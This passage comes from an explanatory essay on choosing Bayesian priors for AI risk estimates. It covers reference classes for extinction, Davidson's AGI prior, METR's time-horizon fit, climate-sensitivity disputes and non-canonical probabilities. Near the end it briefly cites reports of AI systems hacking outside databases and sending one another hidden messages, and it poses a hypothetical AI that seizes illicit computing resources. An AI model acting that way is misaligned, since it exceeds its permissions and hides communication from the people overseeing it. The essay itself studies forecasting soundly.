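The Forecasting Research Institute's median forecasts of 2% to 10% fall within his range for extinction, although they are for a less extreme outcome and a later date. The agreement means little, because the top of his range is almost 1,700 times the bottom and most other forecasts would fit inside it too.

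### How the count of inventions changes the answer

The past-inventions class shows most clearly how counting affects the result. Freitas-Groff went through a timeline of historic inventions and picked out those for which he could tell a story of how they might have risked something like extinction. None of them caused it. He started from the Jeffreys prior, Beta(0.5, 0.5), so the formula for zero-event data, a/(a+b+n), becomes

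0.5 / (1 + n) = 1 / (2 + 2n)

where n is the number of threatening inventions. He counted them in three ways. One count includes every threatening invention. Another includes only distinct categories, so that an invention doesn't count separately from the one it replaced. For the remaining count, he worked out what share of today's emerging technologies could plausibly threaten extinction and used it to estimate how many past technologies would have seemed threatening in their time.

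Solving the formula for n gives the approximate count behind each published result. The last two columns below show the estimates that the same counts produce with two other priors from the previous section.

| What counts as a case | Implied n | Beta(0.5, 0.5) | Uniform, Beta(1, 1) | Beta(0.01, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each threatening invention | 81 | 0.61% | 1.2% | 0.012% |
| Each distinct category | 9 | 5.0% | 9.1% | 0.10% |
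| Estimate from emerging technologies | 6.9 | 6.33% | 11.2% | 0.13% |

Every row has zero extinctions, so the tenfold spread in the Beta(0.5, 0.5) column comes entirely from the count of inventions. Changing the prior as well widens the spread to about 900-fold.

The choice of count depends on how many independent tests humanity has passed. If dynamite and TNT are both on the list, surviving the second adds little evidence beyond surviving the first, so counting every invention separately would overstate the evidence for safety. Counting by category avoids this, but it requires drawing boundaries between categories, and Freitas-Groff describes his definitions as subjective.

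He also calculated an upper bound for each count, similar to the rule of three but stricter. Each bound is the extinction rate at which a record with no extinctions would have had only a 1% chance of occurring, and the bounds range from 5.5% to 48.7%. He suggests treating even his main results for this class as upper bounds, because they start from a 50% chance of extinction and ignore the hundreds of thousands of years that humans have already survived.

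The estimate depends on the choice of reference class even when there are past events to count. Freitas-Groff used the same method to estimate the chance that an invention transforms the world, which has happened several times. The result is 17.8% if the class contains categories of inventions that could have seemed transformative beforehand, and 1.25% if it contains historic inventions in general.

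### Davidson's prior for human-level AI

Davidson's 2021 report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy applies reference classes to another unprecedented event, the arrival of AGI. He defines AGI as computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He imagines someone isolated since 1956, the year of the Dartmouth conference, which is usually considered the start of AI research. This person has learned only how much labour and computing power went into AI each year, and that AGI has not arrived. Davidson asks what probability this person should give to AGI arriving by 2036.

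Laplace's rule gives 20%, but it would also have given the scientists at Dartmouth a 50% chance of AGI within a year and a 91% chance within ten. Davidson rejects it because very ambitious research projects rarely succeed in their first year, and because its estimates depend on the length of a trial.

His alternative has four inputs. The first-trial probability is the chance that the first trial produces AGI. The number of virtual successes sets how firmly the forecaster holds to that probability, and corresponds to a in the Beta formulas, since "success" here means the arrival of AGI. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) gives an example with a first-trial probability of 1 in 100. After 100 failed trials, the chance on the next trial is 1 in 200 with one virtual success, but 1 in 110 with ten. The start date is when the forecaster begins counting failures.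 The last input is the definition of a trial, which can be a calendar year, a 1% increase in all the research done so far, or a 1% increase in the computing power behind the largest AI system.

With one virtual success and a first-trial probability of 1/N, the chance that AGI arrives within the next m trials, after n trials without it, is

m / (N − 1 + n + m)

Laplace's rule assigns a probability of 1 in 2 to success on the first trial. After 64 yearly trials without success from 1956 to 2020, it gives a probability of 16/81, or 20%, that success comes in the 16 trials remaining until 2036. With a first-trial probability of 1 in 300, the result is 16/379, or 4.2%.

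The answer therefore depends mostly on N, which Davidson chooses using four reference classes. To illustrate the method, he supposes that researchers solve 25% of hard computer science problems within 20 years. The formula then gives a first-trial probability of 1 in 61. His actual classes give the following values.

| Reference class | First-trial probability per year | How informative Davidson finds it |
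|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious research field is trying to build | At least 1/3,000; conservative estimate 1/300, optimistic 1/50 | Most |
| Technologies that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | Somewhat |
| High-impact technologies that researchers were pursuing in 2020 | Below 1/100, or below 1/300 on a stricter reading | Weakly |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | Least |

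The conjectures have the best data, but proving a theorem is not much like building AGI. For the class he considers most relevant, he used 11 successful research efforts, which took a median of 75 years, and he had to adjust for having selected successes. He settles on a range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, with a central value of 1 in 300, and says others could reasonably differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more.

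Across that range, the chance of AGI by 2036 is between 1.5% and 8.9% with yearly trials. The number of virtual successes and the start date matter little when the first-trial probability is this low, because a long run of failures is then unsurprising. The definition of a trial matters more. Davidson's central estimate is 4% when trials are defined by calendar years, 8% when they are defined by research and 15% when they are defined by computing power. The last two are higher because research and computing power were growing fast enough to fit many trials into 16 years. Combining these versions, he estimates about an 8% chance by 2036, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%, and about 20% by 2100.

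The combined estimate also allows for AGI being impossible. Davidson gives this a prior probability of 20% in his low-end version and 10% in the other two. Each year without AGI raises that probability, much as each clean trial did in Haldane's calculation, but the size of the increase depends on how easy AGI seemed at the start. With yearly trials and a first-trial probability of 1 in 300, 64 years of failure raise the 20% to only 23%. Allowing for impossibility then lowers the chance of AGI by 2036 from 4.2% to 3.2%. With Laplace's first-trial probability of one half, the same 64 years would raise the 20% to 94%, because an easy project would almost certainly have succeeded by then. Davidson gives such large shifts toward "impossible" as another reason to avoid first-trial probabilities much above 1 in 100.

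The framework deliberately leaves out evidence of how close researchers are to AGI. In 2021 Davidson thought this made its near-term estimates too high, because the best systems of the time were far less capable than AGI. By 2026 the omission could just as well make them too low. If AGI has not arrived by the end of 2026, the central yearly version puts the chance for the following year at 1 in 370, compared with 1 in 364 at the end of 2020, however much AI systems have improved in between. Davidson meant his figures as a prior to be updated with such evidence, so a 2026 forecast that uses it can differ from them without either being wrong.

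### The dispute over choosing a class

Research on forecasting supports starting from base rates. Freitas-Groff cites a 1993 essay by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo, who compared predictions based on the details of a plan with predictions based on the record of similar plans. They argued that, when both methods are applied with equal skill, the second is "much more likely to yield a realistic estimate". Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner likewise reported that the best forecasters usually start from a base rate and then adjust it. Base rates also give people a reference point for very small probabilities, since few can judge intuitively whether a risk is 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000.

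The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky has objected that people use base rates to end conversations, by telling anyone who argues from the details of a case that such arguments are unreliable. Freitas-Groff agrees that this would be a misuse and treats his reference classes as a starting point. He also discusses "reference-class tennis", the complaint that each side keeps answering the other's comparison with one that suits it better. He replies that some classes are more plausible than others, and that listing them at least shows which comparison someone must rely on to reach a high or low estimate.

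That answer is only partly convincing. Forecasting research mostly supports using base rates when people can check the outcomes and broadly agree on the class. In Freitas-Groff's exercise, the two classes he trusts most have averages of 6.7% and 0.005%, which differ by a factor of more than 1,200. Someone who thinks of AI as a new dominant species will start near the higher figure, and someone who thinks of it as one more alleged threat will start near the lower. The exercise makes the source of their disagreement clear, but to settle it they would have to discuss whether AI systems will pursue goals of their own and be able to overpower people, which is probably what they disagreed about in the first place.

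This problem affects Davidson's estimate less because his reference classes give more similar results. The chance of AGI by 2036 varies about sixfold across his preferred range. But that similarity depends partly on which classes he included. His reviewers suggested others, including ancient ambitions such as immortality, teleportation and turning lead into gold cheaply. People have wanted these for centuries and achieved none of them, so a forecaster who used them as the model for AGI would start with a much lower probability.

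A base rate is therefore most useful when several plausible reference classes give similar numbers. When they don't, a single average hides the disagreement, and publishing the classes and weights so that others can change them is better. Freitas-Groff did this with a spreadsheet and Davidson with an online tool. Neither can answer the objection in *AI as Normal Technology* that nobody has validated such methods on events like extinction.

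### Priors from ratings instead of counts

An analyst can also set a prior by rating the system's properties, without counting past cases. *CENTRY* (Banerjee and Raju, 2026) proposes a risk model of this kind that monitors a deployed AI system and keeps updating its estimated risk. The risk model needs a starting prior for each of three components: the data, the hardware, and the model or algorithm. The paper compares the prior for the data with a film rating, which a board bases on a film's content without predicting how a particular audience will behave. Assessors would rate the data on where they came from and whether they contain harmful material, the hardware on properties such as computing power and memory, and the model or algorithm on properties such as robustness and interpretability.

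Such a rating is hard to turn into a probability distribution. A film board only has to decide that one film is less suitable for children than another, but a prior for a failure rate needs numbers, which a reference class would supply from its counts. Banerjee and Raju leave the method to each field of application. Where knowledge is weak, they suggest using wide priors and checking how much the results depend on them.

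Banerjee and Raju support their model with theorems and a worked example, not an experiment. In the example, an assistant for clinicians gives an unusually confident answer about combining two medicines, and the model assigns a 97.7% probability to elevated risk from the assistant's data. They chose the inputs to illustrate the calculation and did not derive them from real data. They also describe how to test their model, for instance by deliberately degrading a system's data and checking whether the risk rating for data rises while the ratings for the system's hardware and model stay roughly the same. Such a test would show whether the ratings respond to the right component, but checking the priors would also require records of how often systems with similar ratings later caused harm.

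## How a wrong prior distorts the estimate

Developers seldom have records that would show in advance whether a prior for a new AI system is good. Some wrong priors do little harm because the data soon correct them, but others leave the analyst with an estimate that stays wrong even as it becomes more precise.

### Zero probability on the truth

The tester in the first section allowed her coding agent only two possible failure rates, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. Suppose the true rate is 1 in 20, and the agent destroys data in 10 of her 200 tasks. That result is almost two billion times as probable at 1 in 100 as at 1 in 1,000, so she becomes practically certain that the rate is 1 in 100, which is only a fifth of the true rate. Further testing won't help. She gave the true rate a prior probability of zero, and it stays at zero because Bayes' rule multiplies each prior probability by a likelihood.

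If she had put even 0.1% on a rate of 1 in 20 before the test, she would put about 97% on it afterwards. Cromwell's rule is the advice to assign zero probability only to logical impossibilities. It is named after Oliver Cromwell's plea to the Church of Scotland to consider that it might be mistaken.

Her posterior contains no sign of the problem, since its probabilities still add up to one. She can find it by checking how well her favoured rate predicted the data. At a rate of 1 in 100, the chance of ten or more failures in 200 tasks is only about 1 in 25,000. Such a mismatch shows that some assumption is wrong, but not which one, since a faulty test or clustered failures could also cause it.

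### Too much confidence

A prior can give every rate some probability and still outweigh the data. Suppose an agent fails on 5 of 100 real tasks. An analyst with a Beta(1, 999) prior, which carries as much weight as 1,000 observed tasks, gets a posterior mean failure rate of 6/1,100, or 0.55%. With the Jeffreys prior, it is 5.5/101, or 5.4%. The first analyst is also 97.5% sure that the rate is below 1.1%, although the agent failed on 5% of its tasks.

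Before the test, that prior implied a chance of about 1 in 176,000 of five or more failures. An analyst who gets such a result has good reason to doubt the virtual tasks. The Beta formula doesn't allow for this doubt, because it gives the virtual tasks the same weight however much they differ from the real ones.

More data correct this error, but slowly. If the agent keeps failing on 5% of its tasks, the estimate reaches 2.5%, half the true rate, after 960 tasks and 4% after 3,900. Beta(1, 999) can still be a reasonable prior, as in Casey's case, where both the experts and the data supported it.

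### Thin and heavy tails

The tails of a prior are its probabilities for values far from the centre. They hardly affect the estimate unless an observation falls far from the centre, in which case they can determine it.

Suppose a developer believes that an agent fails about once in a million tasks, give or take a factor of ten. A test with about the same uncertainty gives an estimate of 1 in 10. If the developer describes both uncertainties with normal distributions on a logarithmic scale, the posterior is centred halfway between the two estimates on that scale, at about 1 in 3,000. Its 95% range runs from 1 in 77,000 to 1 in 130, which excludes both the original belief and the test result.

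The normal distribution has thin tails, so its probabilities fall extremely fast with distance from the peak. The Cauchy distribution has a similar peak but heavy tails, which fall only as the inverse square of that distance. A Cauchy prior of the same width allows for the analyst's belief being badly wrong, and with a normal test error it moves the estimate to about 1 in 28, close to the test result. If the prior is normal and the test error has the heavy tails, the analyst has allowed for a badly wrong test instead, and the estimate stays at about 1 in 360,000. It is best to decide which of these errors is more likely before seeing the test result.

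### The dispute over climate sensitivity

Climate scientists argued for years about the upper tail of climate sensitivity, the eventual warming caused by a doubling of carbon dioxide. In 2007 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change judged that the value was likely between 2 and 4.5°C, but many published estimates gave more than a 5% chance to values above 6°C. Annan and Hargreaves (2011), in *On the generation and interpretation of probabilistic estimates of climate sensitivity*, blamed this on the common use of a uniform prior. With priors they considered reasonable, the 95% upper limit fell to about 4°C.

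Nine years later, Annan and Hargreaves analysed three kinds of evidence, each with three priors, in *Bayesian deconstruction of climate sensitivity estimates using simple models* (2020). Sensitivity S is 3.7/λ, where λ is the extra heat the planet loses to space for each degree of warming. One prior was uniform in S and another uniform in λ, both between 0.37 and 10. The third was half of a Cauchy distribution, with a median of 5°C. The table shows the 5–95% ranges they found for S, in °C. The bottom row follows from the priors' formulas.

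| Evidence | Uniform in S | Uniform in λ | Half-Cauchy in S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last ice age | 1.0–4.2 | 0.5–3.0 | 1.0–3.8 |
| Warming since the 19th century | 1.2–6.3 | 1.0–3.1 | 1.1–5.0 |
| Year-to-year variation | 1.2–6.9 | 1.1–3.2 | 1.2–5.2 |
| Prior chance that S exceeds 5°C | 52% | 4% | 50% |

Before any data, the two uniform priors differ thirteenfold on the probability that S exceeds 5°C, though either could be defended as an expression of ignorance. The half-Cauchy prior gives high values about as much probability in total as the prior uniform in S, but it makes values near 2°C three times as probable as values near 8°C, so its upper limits are lower.

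The uniform prior on S also needs an upper bound, which most researchers set at 10°C. When S is very large, λ is close to zero, and the observations can't fully exclude a λ of zero. Each degree added to the bound therefore adds some probability to the tail. In the bottom line of evidence, doubling the bound to 20°C raises the 95% limit from 6.9°C to about 12°C. The prior gives values above the bound zero probability, so no data could support them.

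David Frame and Myles Allen had proposed the uniform prior to show what someone with no prior knowledge could learn about climate sensitivity from a study. They also held that the data could not rule out high sensitivity if the oceans absorb heat quickly. *Climate Audit*, a blog critical of mainstream climate research, answered in *Paper justifying AR4’s use of a uniform prior for estimating climate sensitivity* (2014) that this combination would have warmed the oceans more than is consistent with observations. Curry, a climate scientist, criticized both sides in *Probabilistic(?) estimates of climate sensitivity* (2011), arguing that ignorance about sensitivity was too deep for any single probability distribution, including the one Annan and Hargreaves preferred.

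Sherwood, Webb and colleagues (2020), including Annan and Hargreaves, later narrowed the range in *An assessment of Earth's climate sensitivity using multiple lines of evidence*. They combined knowledge of climate processes with historical and ancient records and found a 66% range of 2.6 to 3.9°C, which stayed between 2.3 and 4.5°C when they varied their assumptions. All three lines of evidence were hard to reconcile with values below 2°C, which counts against the prior uniform in λ, since it had given medians of about 1.5°C. If the 66% range leaves equal probability on each side, there is a 17% chance that sensitivity is above 3.9°C. Annan and Hargreaves were right about the uniform prior, but their own replacement, which in 2011 put only a 5% chance above about 4°C, also seems to have understated the upper tail.

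### The dismal theorem

The economist Martin Weitzman argued in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) that heavy tails can arise even when an analyst starts from a thin-tailed model. He assumed that the logarithm of future consumption, after climate damage, is normally distributed with a known mean and an unknown standard deviation s. The analyst estimates s from n observations, using a prior proportional to 1/s^k, a form that doesn't depend on the unit of measurement.

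Averaging the normal curve over all the values of s that remain possible produces a Student-t distribution. It resembles the normal curve in the middle, but its tails shrink only as a power of the distance, with exponent n + k. With ten degrees of freedom, an outcome more than six times the estimated spread below the mean has a chance of about 1 in 15,000, compared with about 1 in a billion under the normal curve.

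People value an extra unit of consumption more when they are poorer. In Weitzman's model, that value grows exponentially as the logarithm of consumption falls, while the probability of so large a fall shrinks more slowly. The expected value of an extra unit of future consumption is therefore infinite for any finite number of observations, n.

To get a finite answer, Weitzman set a floor under consumption, based on what society would pay to avoid its own destruction. Valuing civilization at 100 times yearly consumption puts the floor at about 1% of present consumption, where an extra unit of consumption is worth about 10,000 times as much as today. Valuing it at 1,000 times puts the floor at about 0.1%, where an extra unit is worth about a million times as much. Under his dismal theorem, the expected value grows without limit as the value placed on civilization grows, however many observations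 the analyst has.

William Nordhaus, another climate economist, accepted that the choice of distribution matters, but concluded in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that the theorem holds only under limited conditions, which leave out a wide range of uncertain situations. For instance, the result is finite if the prior for s falls faster than any power of 1/s. Weitzman conceded this but replied that the result would then depend critically on that prior. Annan and Hargreaves's half-Cauchy prior can still give an infinite expected loss. One of the two acknowledged in a blog post, *uniform prior dead at last* (2009), that with Weitzman's kind of utility function this would happen even for one extra part per million of carbon dioxide.

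*Testing the dismal theorem* checked whether climate models produce tails this heavy by estimating the tails of the social cost of carbon, the damage from an extra tonne of emissions. Two of three widely used models did not support the theorem, while the third did at low discount rates. A wider set of published estimates gave it qualified support. These tests concern the tails of model outputs, which depend on the distributions modellers put in.

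Weitzman's infinity is therefore a poor guide to the actual size of the danger, but it shows that an expected loss can depend mainly on the part of the prior that data hardly affect. Expected deaths from an AI catastrophe can't be infinite, because the population is finite, but the tail can still account for most of them. A 1% chance of eight billion deaths adds 80 million to the expected total, and a 0.01% chance adds 800,000. Both probabilities are consistent with no such event having occurred so far.

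### A wrong model of the process

An estimate can also fail because the likelihood is wrong, and the result can look like the effect of a bad prior. After five years without an event, the time-invariant rule puts the chance of one in the next year at 1/6, or 17%. That calculation assumes a constant rate. Suppose instead that the hazard has doubled every year and doubles again next year, perhaps because people use the systems more and give them more authority. Counting the first year as one unit of exposure, the record covers 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 units, and the next year adds 32. The same rule, applied to exposure instead of years, gives

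32 / (31 + 32) ≈ 51%

Suppose safety work has halved the hazard every year and does so again. If the most recent year counts as one unit of exposure, the past total is still 31 units, but the next year adds only half a unit, so the chance falls to 1.6%. All three forecasts use the same prior and the same five quiet years.

A higher prior would close the gap between the first two forecasts for only one year. Raising the number of virtual events from 1 to about 3.9 would lift the constant-rate forecast from 17% to 51%. After ten quiet years, however, the adjusted forecast would have fallen to 31%, while the doubling model would still give about 50%. A long quiet record is not reassuring under a doubling hazard, as it is under a constant rate, because the coming year always carries more exposure than all earlier years combined.

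Correlated trials cause a different distortion by making the sample seem larger than it is. Imagine 1,000 test tasks made up of 20 groups, each with 50 variations on one prompt. If an agent that handles one variation safely will probably handle the others safely too, the later ones add little evidence. A standard approximation for the number of independent trials that such a test is worth is

n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

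where m is the size of each group and ρ is the correlation within it. With ρ = 0.5, the 1,000 tasks are worth only about 39. After a test without failures, a uniform prior gives an estimated failure rate of 0.1% if the tester counts 1,000 tasks, and 2.4% if she counts 39. A developer who runs many more variations of the same prompts will see the estimate fall further without learning much about other prompts.

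### When data overcome a prior

The Bernstein–von Mises theorem gives conditions under which the choice of prior stops mattering. *Bernstein - von Mises theorem and misspecified models* (Bochkina, 2022) presents a version that assumes the observations are independent, the model is correct and the true value lies inside the possible range. The prior must be continuous around the true value and give that neighbourhood some probability. As data accumulate, the posterior then approaches a normal distribution centred close to the true value, with a width that depends on the data and not on the prior.

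The theorem describes a limit, and an estimate that starts from a strong but wrong prior can need a lot of data to get close to it. If an agent's true failure rate is 5%, the error from the Beta(1, 999) prior becomes smaller than ordinary sampling error only after about 49,000 tasks.

*Bernstein-von Mises theorem for log-concave posteriors* (2026) proves versions of the theorem without the usual smoothness assumptions, provided that the logarithms of the prior and the likelihood are concave (never curving upwards). A Beta prior meets this condition only if a and b are both at least 1, so the Jeffreys prior fails it. Cauchy priors also fail it, but the older theorem can still cover both.

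If the model is wrong, the posterior can still become narrow, but around the wrong value. *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (2006) shows that the posterior concentrates near the possibilities allowed by the model that have the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth, which are the ones that make the real data least surprising on average. This divergence is the logarithm of the ratio of the true probability to the model's probability, averaged over data from the real process. That is why the tester who allowed only 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 became certain of 1 in 100 when the true rate was 1 in 20.

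The closest value may be of little use for the decision. Fitting a constant rate to the five years of doubling hazard gives an average of 6.2 units a year, less than a fifth of the next year's 32. Bochkina adds that the width of a misspecified posterior generally doesn't match the real uncertainty. With the 20 groups of similar prompts, treating the tasks as independent would make the posterior for the average failure rate about five times too narrow. More data of the same kind doesn't fix either problem.

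### Forecasters' record on AI progress

Top human forecasters, and more recently AI forecasters, have underestimated the speed of AI progress year after year. In the summer of 2026, they gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics, that year. In September, OpenAI claimed a result on one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem. The same forecasters do very well on most other subjects, and in 2026 specialists offered two explanations for why AI progress is an exception.

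Some see no fault in the method. Advances in AI tend to arrive together, so the many underestimates since 2022 may amount to one large miss, after which forecasts should improve. Suppose forecasters give a 10% chance to each of ten advances, and five or more occur. If the advances are independent, the probability of this is about 1 in 600, which is strong evidence against the forecasters. If all ten depend on a single breakthrough, the probability that they all occur is 10%, which is only weak evidence against them.

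The other explanation is that the usual method of adjusting a base rate fails in AI. Reasoning from a big theory usually does worse than this method, but in AI the people who trusted scaling laws, the regular improvement of models with more computing power and data, may have used the better method. If so, the forecasters formed their priors in the wrong way and should expect to keep underestimating progress until they change those priors.

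The past misses don't help much in choosing between these explanations, because the dispute is about how correlated those misses were. The next few years will be more informative, because another long run of underestimates would count as a second miss even for people who treat the first run as a single event. Telling an AI forecaster to adopt the views of people who expect fast progress does not supply a better prior. According to experts at the Forecasting Research Institute, the AI just raises its estimates on every AI question without working out what those views imply.

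### METR's accidental prior

A prior can also enter an estimate through a software setting. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's time horizon. This is the length of task, in the time a human would need, that the model completes half the time. METR fits a curve in which the chance of success on a task of length t is

1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

where h is the time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a mistake in this fit. Until 3 March 2026, the code looked for the values that maximized

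10 × log-likelihood − β²

instead of the log-likelihood alone. The extra term is a regularization penalty, which pulls β towards zero. For the best-fitting curve, this is equivalent to a normal prior on β centred at zero. A slope of zero would mean that a model does equally well on tasks of one minute and one day, and METR admits that pulling the slope towards it was "not well motivated".

The penalty made every curve slightly too shallow, which raised the 50% horizons of the strongest models and lowered those of weak ones. Fixing it cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%. The strong models were affected more because most of the tests were too easy for them. The suite has about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) counts 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had measured human completion times for only five of them.

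The shape of the curve affects the estimate more than the penalty did. METR's curve has thin tails, so it can put a strong model's chance of failing a very short task at 1 in 1,000 or less. When the model does fail one, the fit flattens the whole curve to give that failure a higher probability. METR tested this by changing Claude Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the change added passes, because the fitted curve became steeper. Reasonable alternatives to METR's curve, some with heavier tails, gave 50% horizons for this model that differed by a factor of about 1.5.

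The mistake was to centre the slope's prior on zero, not to use a prior at all. When METR instead pulled each model's slope towards the average slope of all models, predictions for tasks left out of the fit improved, and they were best when every model had exactly the same slope.

METR's trials are also correlated, since each model typically attempts a task eight times and many tasks resemble one another. METR gives tasks from large families less weight, and one of its alternative fits allows for a correlation of 0.1 between attempts at the same task. By the formula above, eight attempts are then equivalent to about 4.7 independent ones.

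The correction was small compared with the remaining uncertainty. METR's confidence intervals often extend a factor of two in both directions, mostly because the estimates depend heavily on which tasks are in the suite. Leaving out the public tasks cuts Opus 4.6's horizon by 40%, from about 12 hours to just over 7, which is twice the largest effect of the penalty. Outside analysts have even less data. A commenter on *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a LessWrong post that refits METR's public data, warned that with one data point per task, the results of a more detailed Bayesian model would be "very prior-driven".

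## When the evidence cannot choose between priors

A tester with a wrong prior about a coding agent can correct it by running more tasks and seeing how often the agent fails, but nobody can run repeated trials of whether advanced AI ends in catastrophe. Well-informed people's estimates of the probability of such a catastrophe differ by a factor of a hundred or more. *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities*, an essay posted on LessWrong in February 2026, argues that a history without a catastrophe will never make those estimates converge, even for reasoners with unlimited computing power.

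### The argument for non-canonical probabilities

The essay's author calls a probability canonical if all reasonable scientific frameworks reach about the same value from the available evidence. The chance of an extinction-level asteroid impact is canonical, although no human has ever seen such an impact. Astronomers agree on how orbits work, so routine observations of the sky bear on the chance of an impact, and different starting estimates converge. The argument that AI catastrophe is different has four steps:

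1. People reason about AI from rival theories, which disagree about what would cause a catastrophe and not only about how likely it is.
2. These theories predict the same history up to now, in which AI improves and no catastrophe occurs.
3. The likelihood ratio, which is the probability of that history under one theory divided by its probability under the other, is therefore close to 1.
4. Posterior odds are prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, so the prior odds survive almost unchanged.

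The arithmetic is ordinary Bayes' rule, but the claim that the theories predict the same history, which the author calls evidential screening, needs defending.

Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe this century is 10% under one theory and 0.1% under another. Ruth gives the high-risk theory a probability of 90%, and Omar gives it 10%. Weighting the theories by these probabilities gives Ruth a risk estimate of 9.0% and Omar an estimate of 1.1%. If both theories predict no disasters until AI is far more capable than it is today, another year without one is equally probable under each, so neither estimate changes.

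Dropping that assumption makes little difference. If the high-risk theory's 10% probability is spread evenly over the next 75 years, ten years without a catastrophe would lower Ruth's confidence in the theory from 90% to 89.9%. Even a century without one would leave her at 89%, because that outcome has a 90% chance under the high-risk theory. Only a catastrophe would be strong evidence between the theories, since it is 100 times as probable under the high-risk theory as under the other.

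Averaging over many theories, including moderate ones, may not bring Ruth and Omar closer to agreement, because their worldviews can give the same theory different priors. The author draws on Solomonoff induction, in which each extra bit in the shortest program that expresses a theory halves its prior probability. The length of that program depends on the programming language, and the author compares a worldview to such a language. A scenario that is simple to state in one worldview may need a long description in another, and so get a lower prior there.

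If the high-risk theory is ten bits shorter than its rival in Ruth's language and ten bits longer in Omar's, she gives it a probability of 99.9% and he gives it 0.1%. Their estimates of the risk then differ by almost the full 9.9 percentage points between the theories. Including moderate theories doesn't reduce the disagreement if changing the language makes a whole group of high-risk theories simpler and a whole group of low-risk theories more complex. The length of the program needed to translate between the languages limits the disagreement, but nobody has written either worldview as a program, so the size of that limit is unknown. The author also offers no measurement showing that real disagreements have this form.

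### Partial identification and opposite updates

The econometrician Charles Manski's term for this situation is partial identification. Data partially identify a parameter if even an unlimited amount of the same kind of data would leave a range of possible values, and point-identify it if enough data would narrow it to a single value. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) gives the example of someone who knows that one side of a die has a star on it and that two sides do not, but knows nothing about the other three. The chance of rolling a star is then between 1/6 and 4/6, and only a prior about the unknown sides can turn that range into one number. Similarly, a history that fits both theories leaves the risk between 0.1% and 10%, which is a reason to report the range.

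New events can also push people's estimates further apart. The essay imagines a new AI model that finds a large number of zero-day exploits, security flaws unknown to the software's makers. Someone worried about loss of control thinks capabilities are advancing faster than safeguards and raises their estimate. Someone else expects the discovery to prompt governments to regulate in time and lowers theirs. Both can be following Bayes' rule. If Ruth thinks the discovery is twice as probable in a world headed for catastrophe, her estimate rises from 9% to 16.5%. If Omar thinks it is half as probable in such a world, his falls from 1.1% to 0.55%.

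The author models the gap between two such people, measured in log-odds, as a random walk. Suppose the gap is ten steps wide and each event widens or narrows it by one step. If 40% of events widen it, agreement takes 50 events on average, and if 49% do, it takes 500. If more than half widen it, the two people will probably never agree. The average number of events needed is proportional to 1/(1 − 2q), where q is the share of events that widen the gap. It grows steeply as q approaches one half, but much more slowly than the "superexponential" growth the author claims.

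The argument also addresses definitions of existential catastrophe such as the permanent loss of humanity's potential. No finite observation can confirm that a loss is permanent, because recovery might come later. Any rule that labels a simulated future as a catastrophe after a finite time will therefore mislabel some futures, and the author argues that reducing those errors requires detail that neither data nor computation can supply. This is a real problem for that definition, but not for the Forecasting Research Institute's, since survivors could establish whether a tenth of humanity had died within five years.

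### Whether the theories really predict the same history

In the comments on the essay, a reader asked about intelligent aliens whose planet has never been hit by a meteor and who now see one the size of a moon approaching. They could use physics to predict what would happen, even though the event has no precedent. The author agreed, because the aliens know the mechanism, but replied that the mechanism is what people dispute with AI.

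The reader also objected that the world already contains more than enough evidence about algorithms, economics and geopolitics for an ideal reasoner to settle the question. Such a reasoner could even simulate a million civilizations building superintelligence. The author replied that computing power cannot create evidence that distinguishes between theories, and that two theories with identical predictions about the present have a likelihood ratio of 1.

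That last statement is true by definition, but it doesn't show that actual theories of AI risk make identical predictions about the present. Adding an exception for every expected event that didn't occur could make their predictions match, but it would also make a theory longer, and by the author's own standard a longer theory has a lower prior.

Theories that predicted earlier trouble do become less probable when it doesn't happen. Suppose Ruth's 90% is divided equally between two versions of the high-risk theory. According to the gradual version, AI disasters should have been getting worse for years, with an 80% chance of one that killed thousands by now. The sudden version gave such a disaster only a 5% chance, as did the low-risk theory. If none has happened, the gradual version falls from 45% to 15%, the sudden version rises from 45% to 70%, and the low-risk theory rises from 10% to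 16%. The evidence distinguishes the gradual version from the other two theories quite well, but Ruth's estimate of the risk falls only from 9.0% to 8.5%, because most of the lost probability moved to the sudden version, which implies the same risk.

Present events can also raise an estimate. *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's why* lowers its credence in the idea that more intelligent systems will be morally better, because AI systems became more intelligent and still hacked into outside databases and sent one another hidden messages, which they admitted was wrong. It calls this fairly weak evidence.

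The essay's remedy is to find precursors, events that rival camps agree in advance would come before a catastrophe. The camps would also have to agree beforehand whether seeing one should raise or lower their estimates. The essay's example is an AI system that acquires $100 million of illicit computing resources by itself. Suppose Ruth and Omar agree that such an event has a 60% chance of happening by 2030 if the high-risk theory is true and a 5% chance if the low-risk theory is true.

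| | Estimate now | If the precursor appears | If it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 9.0% | 9.9% | 7.9% |
| Omar | 1.1% | 5.8% | 0.5% |
| Gap | 7.9 points | 4.2 points | 7.4 points |

The gap would almost halve if the precursor appeared, but would barely change if it didn't. Omar thinks the precursor has a 10.5% chance of appearing, so he expects the test to close about 11% of the gap on average. Ruth puts the chance at 54.5% and expects the test to close 29%. Several such tests would bring them much closer, provided they agreed on the likelihoods each time.

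### Nobody can record their own extinction

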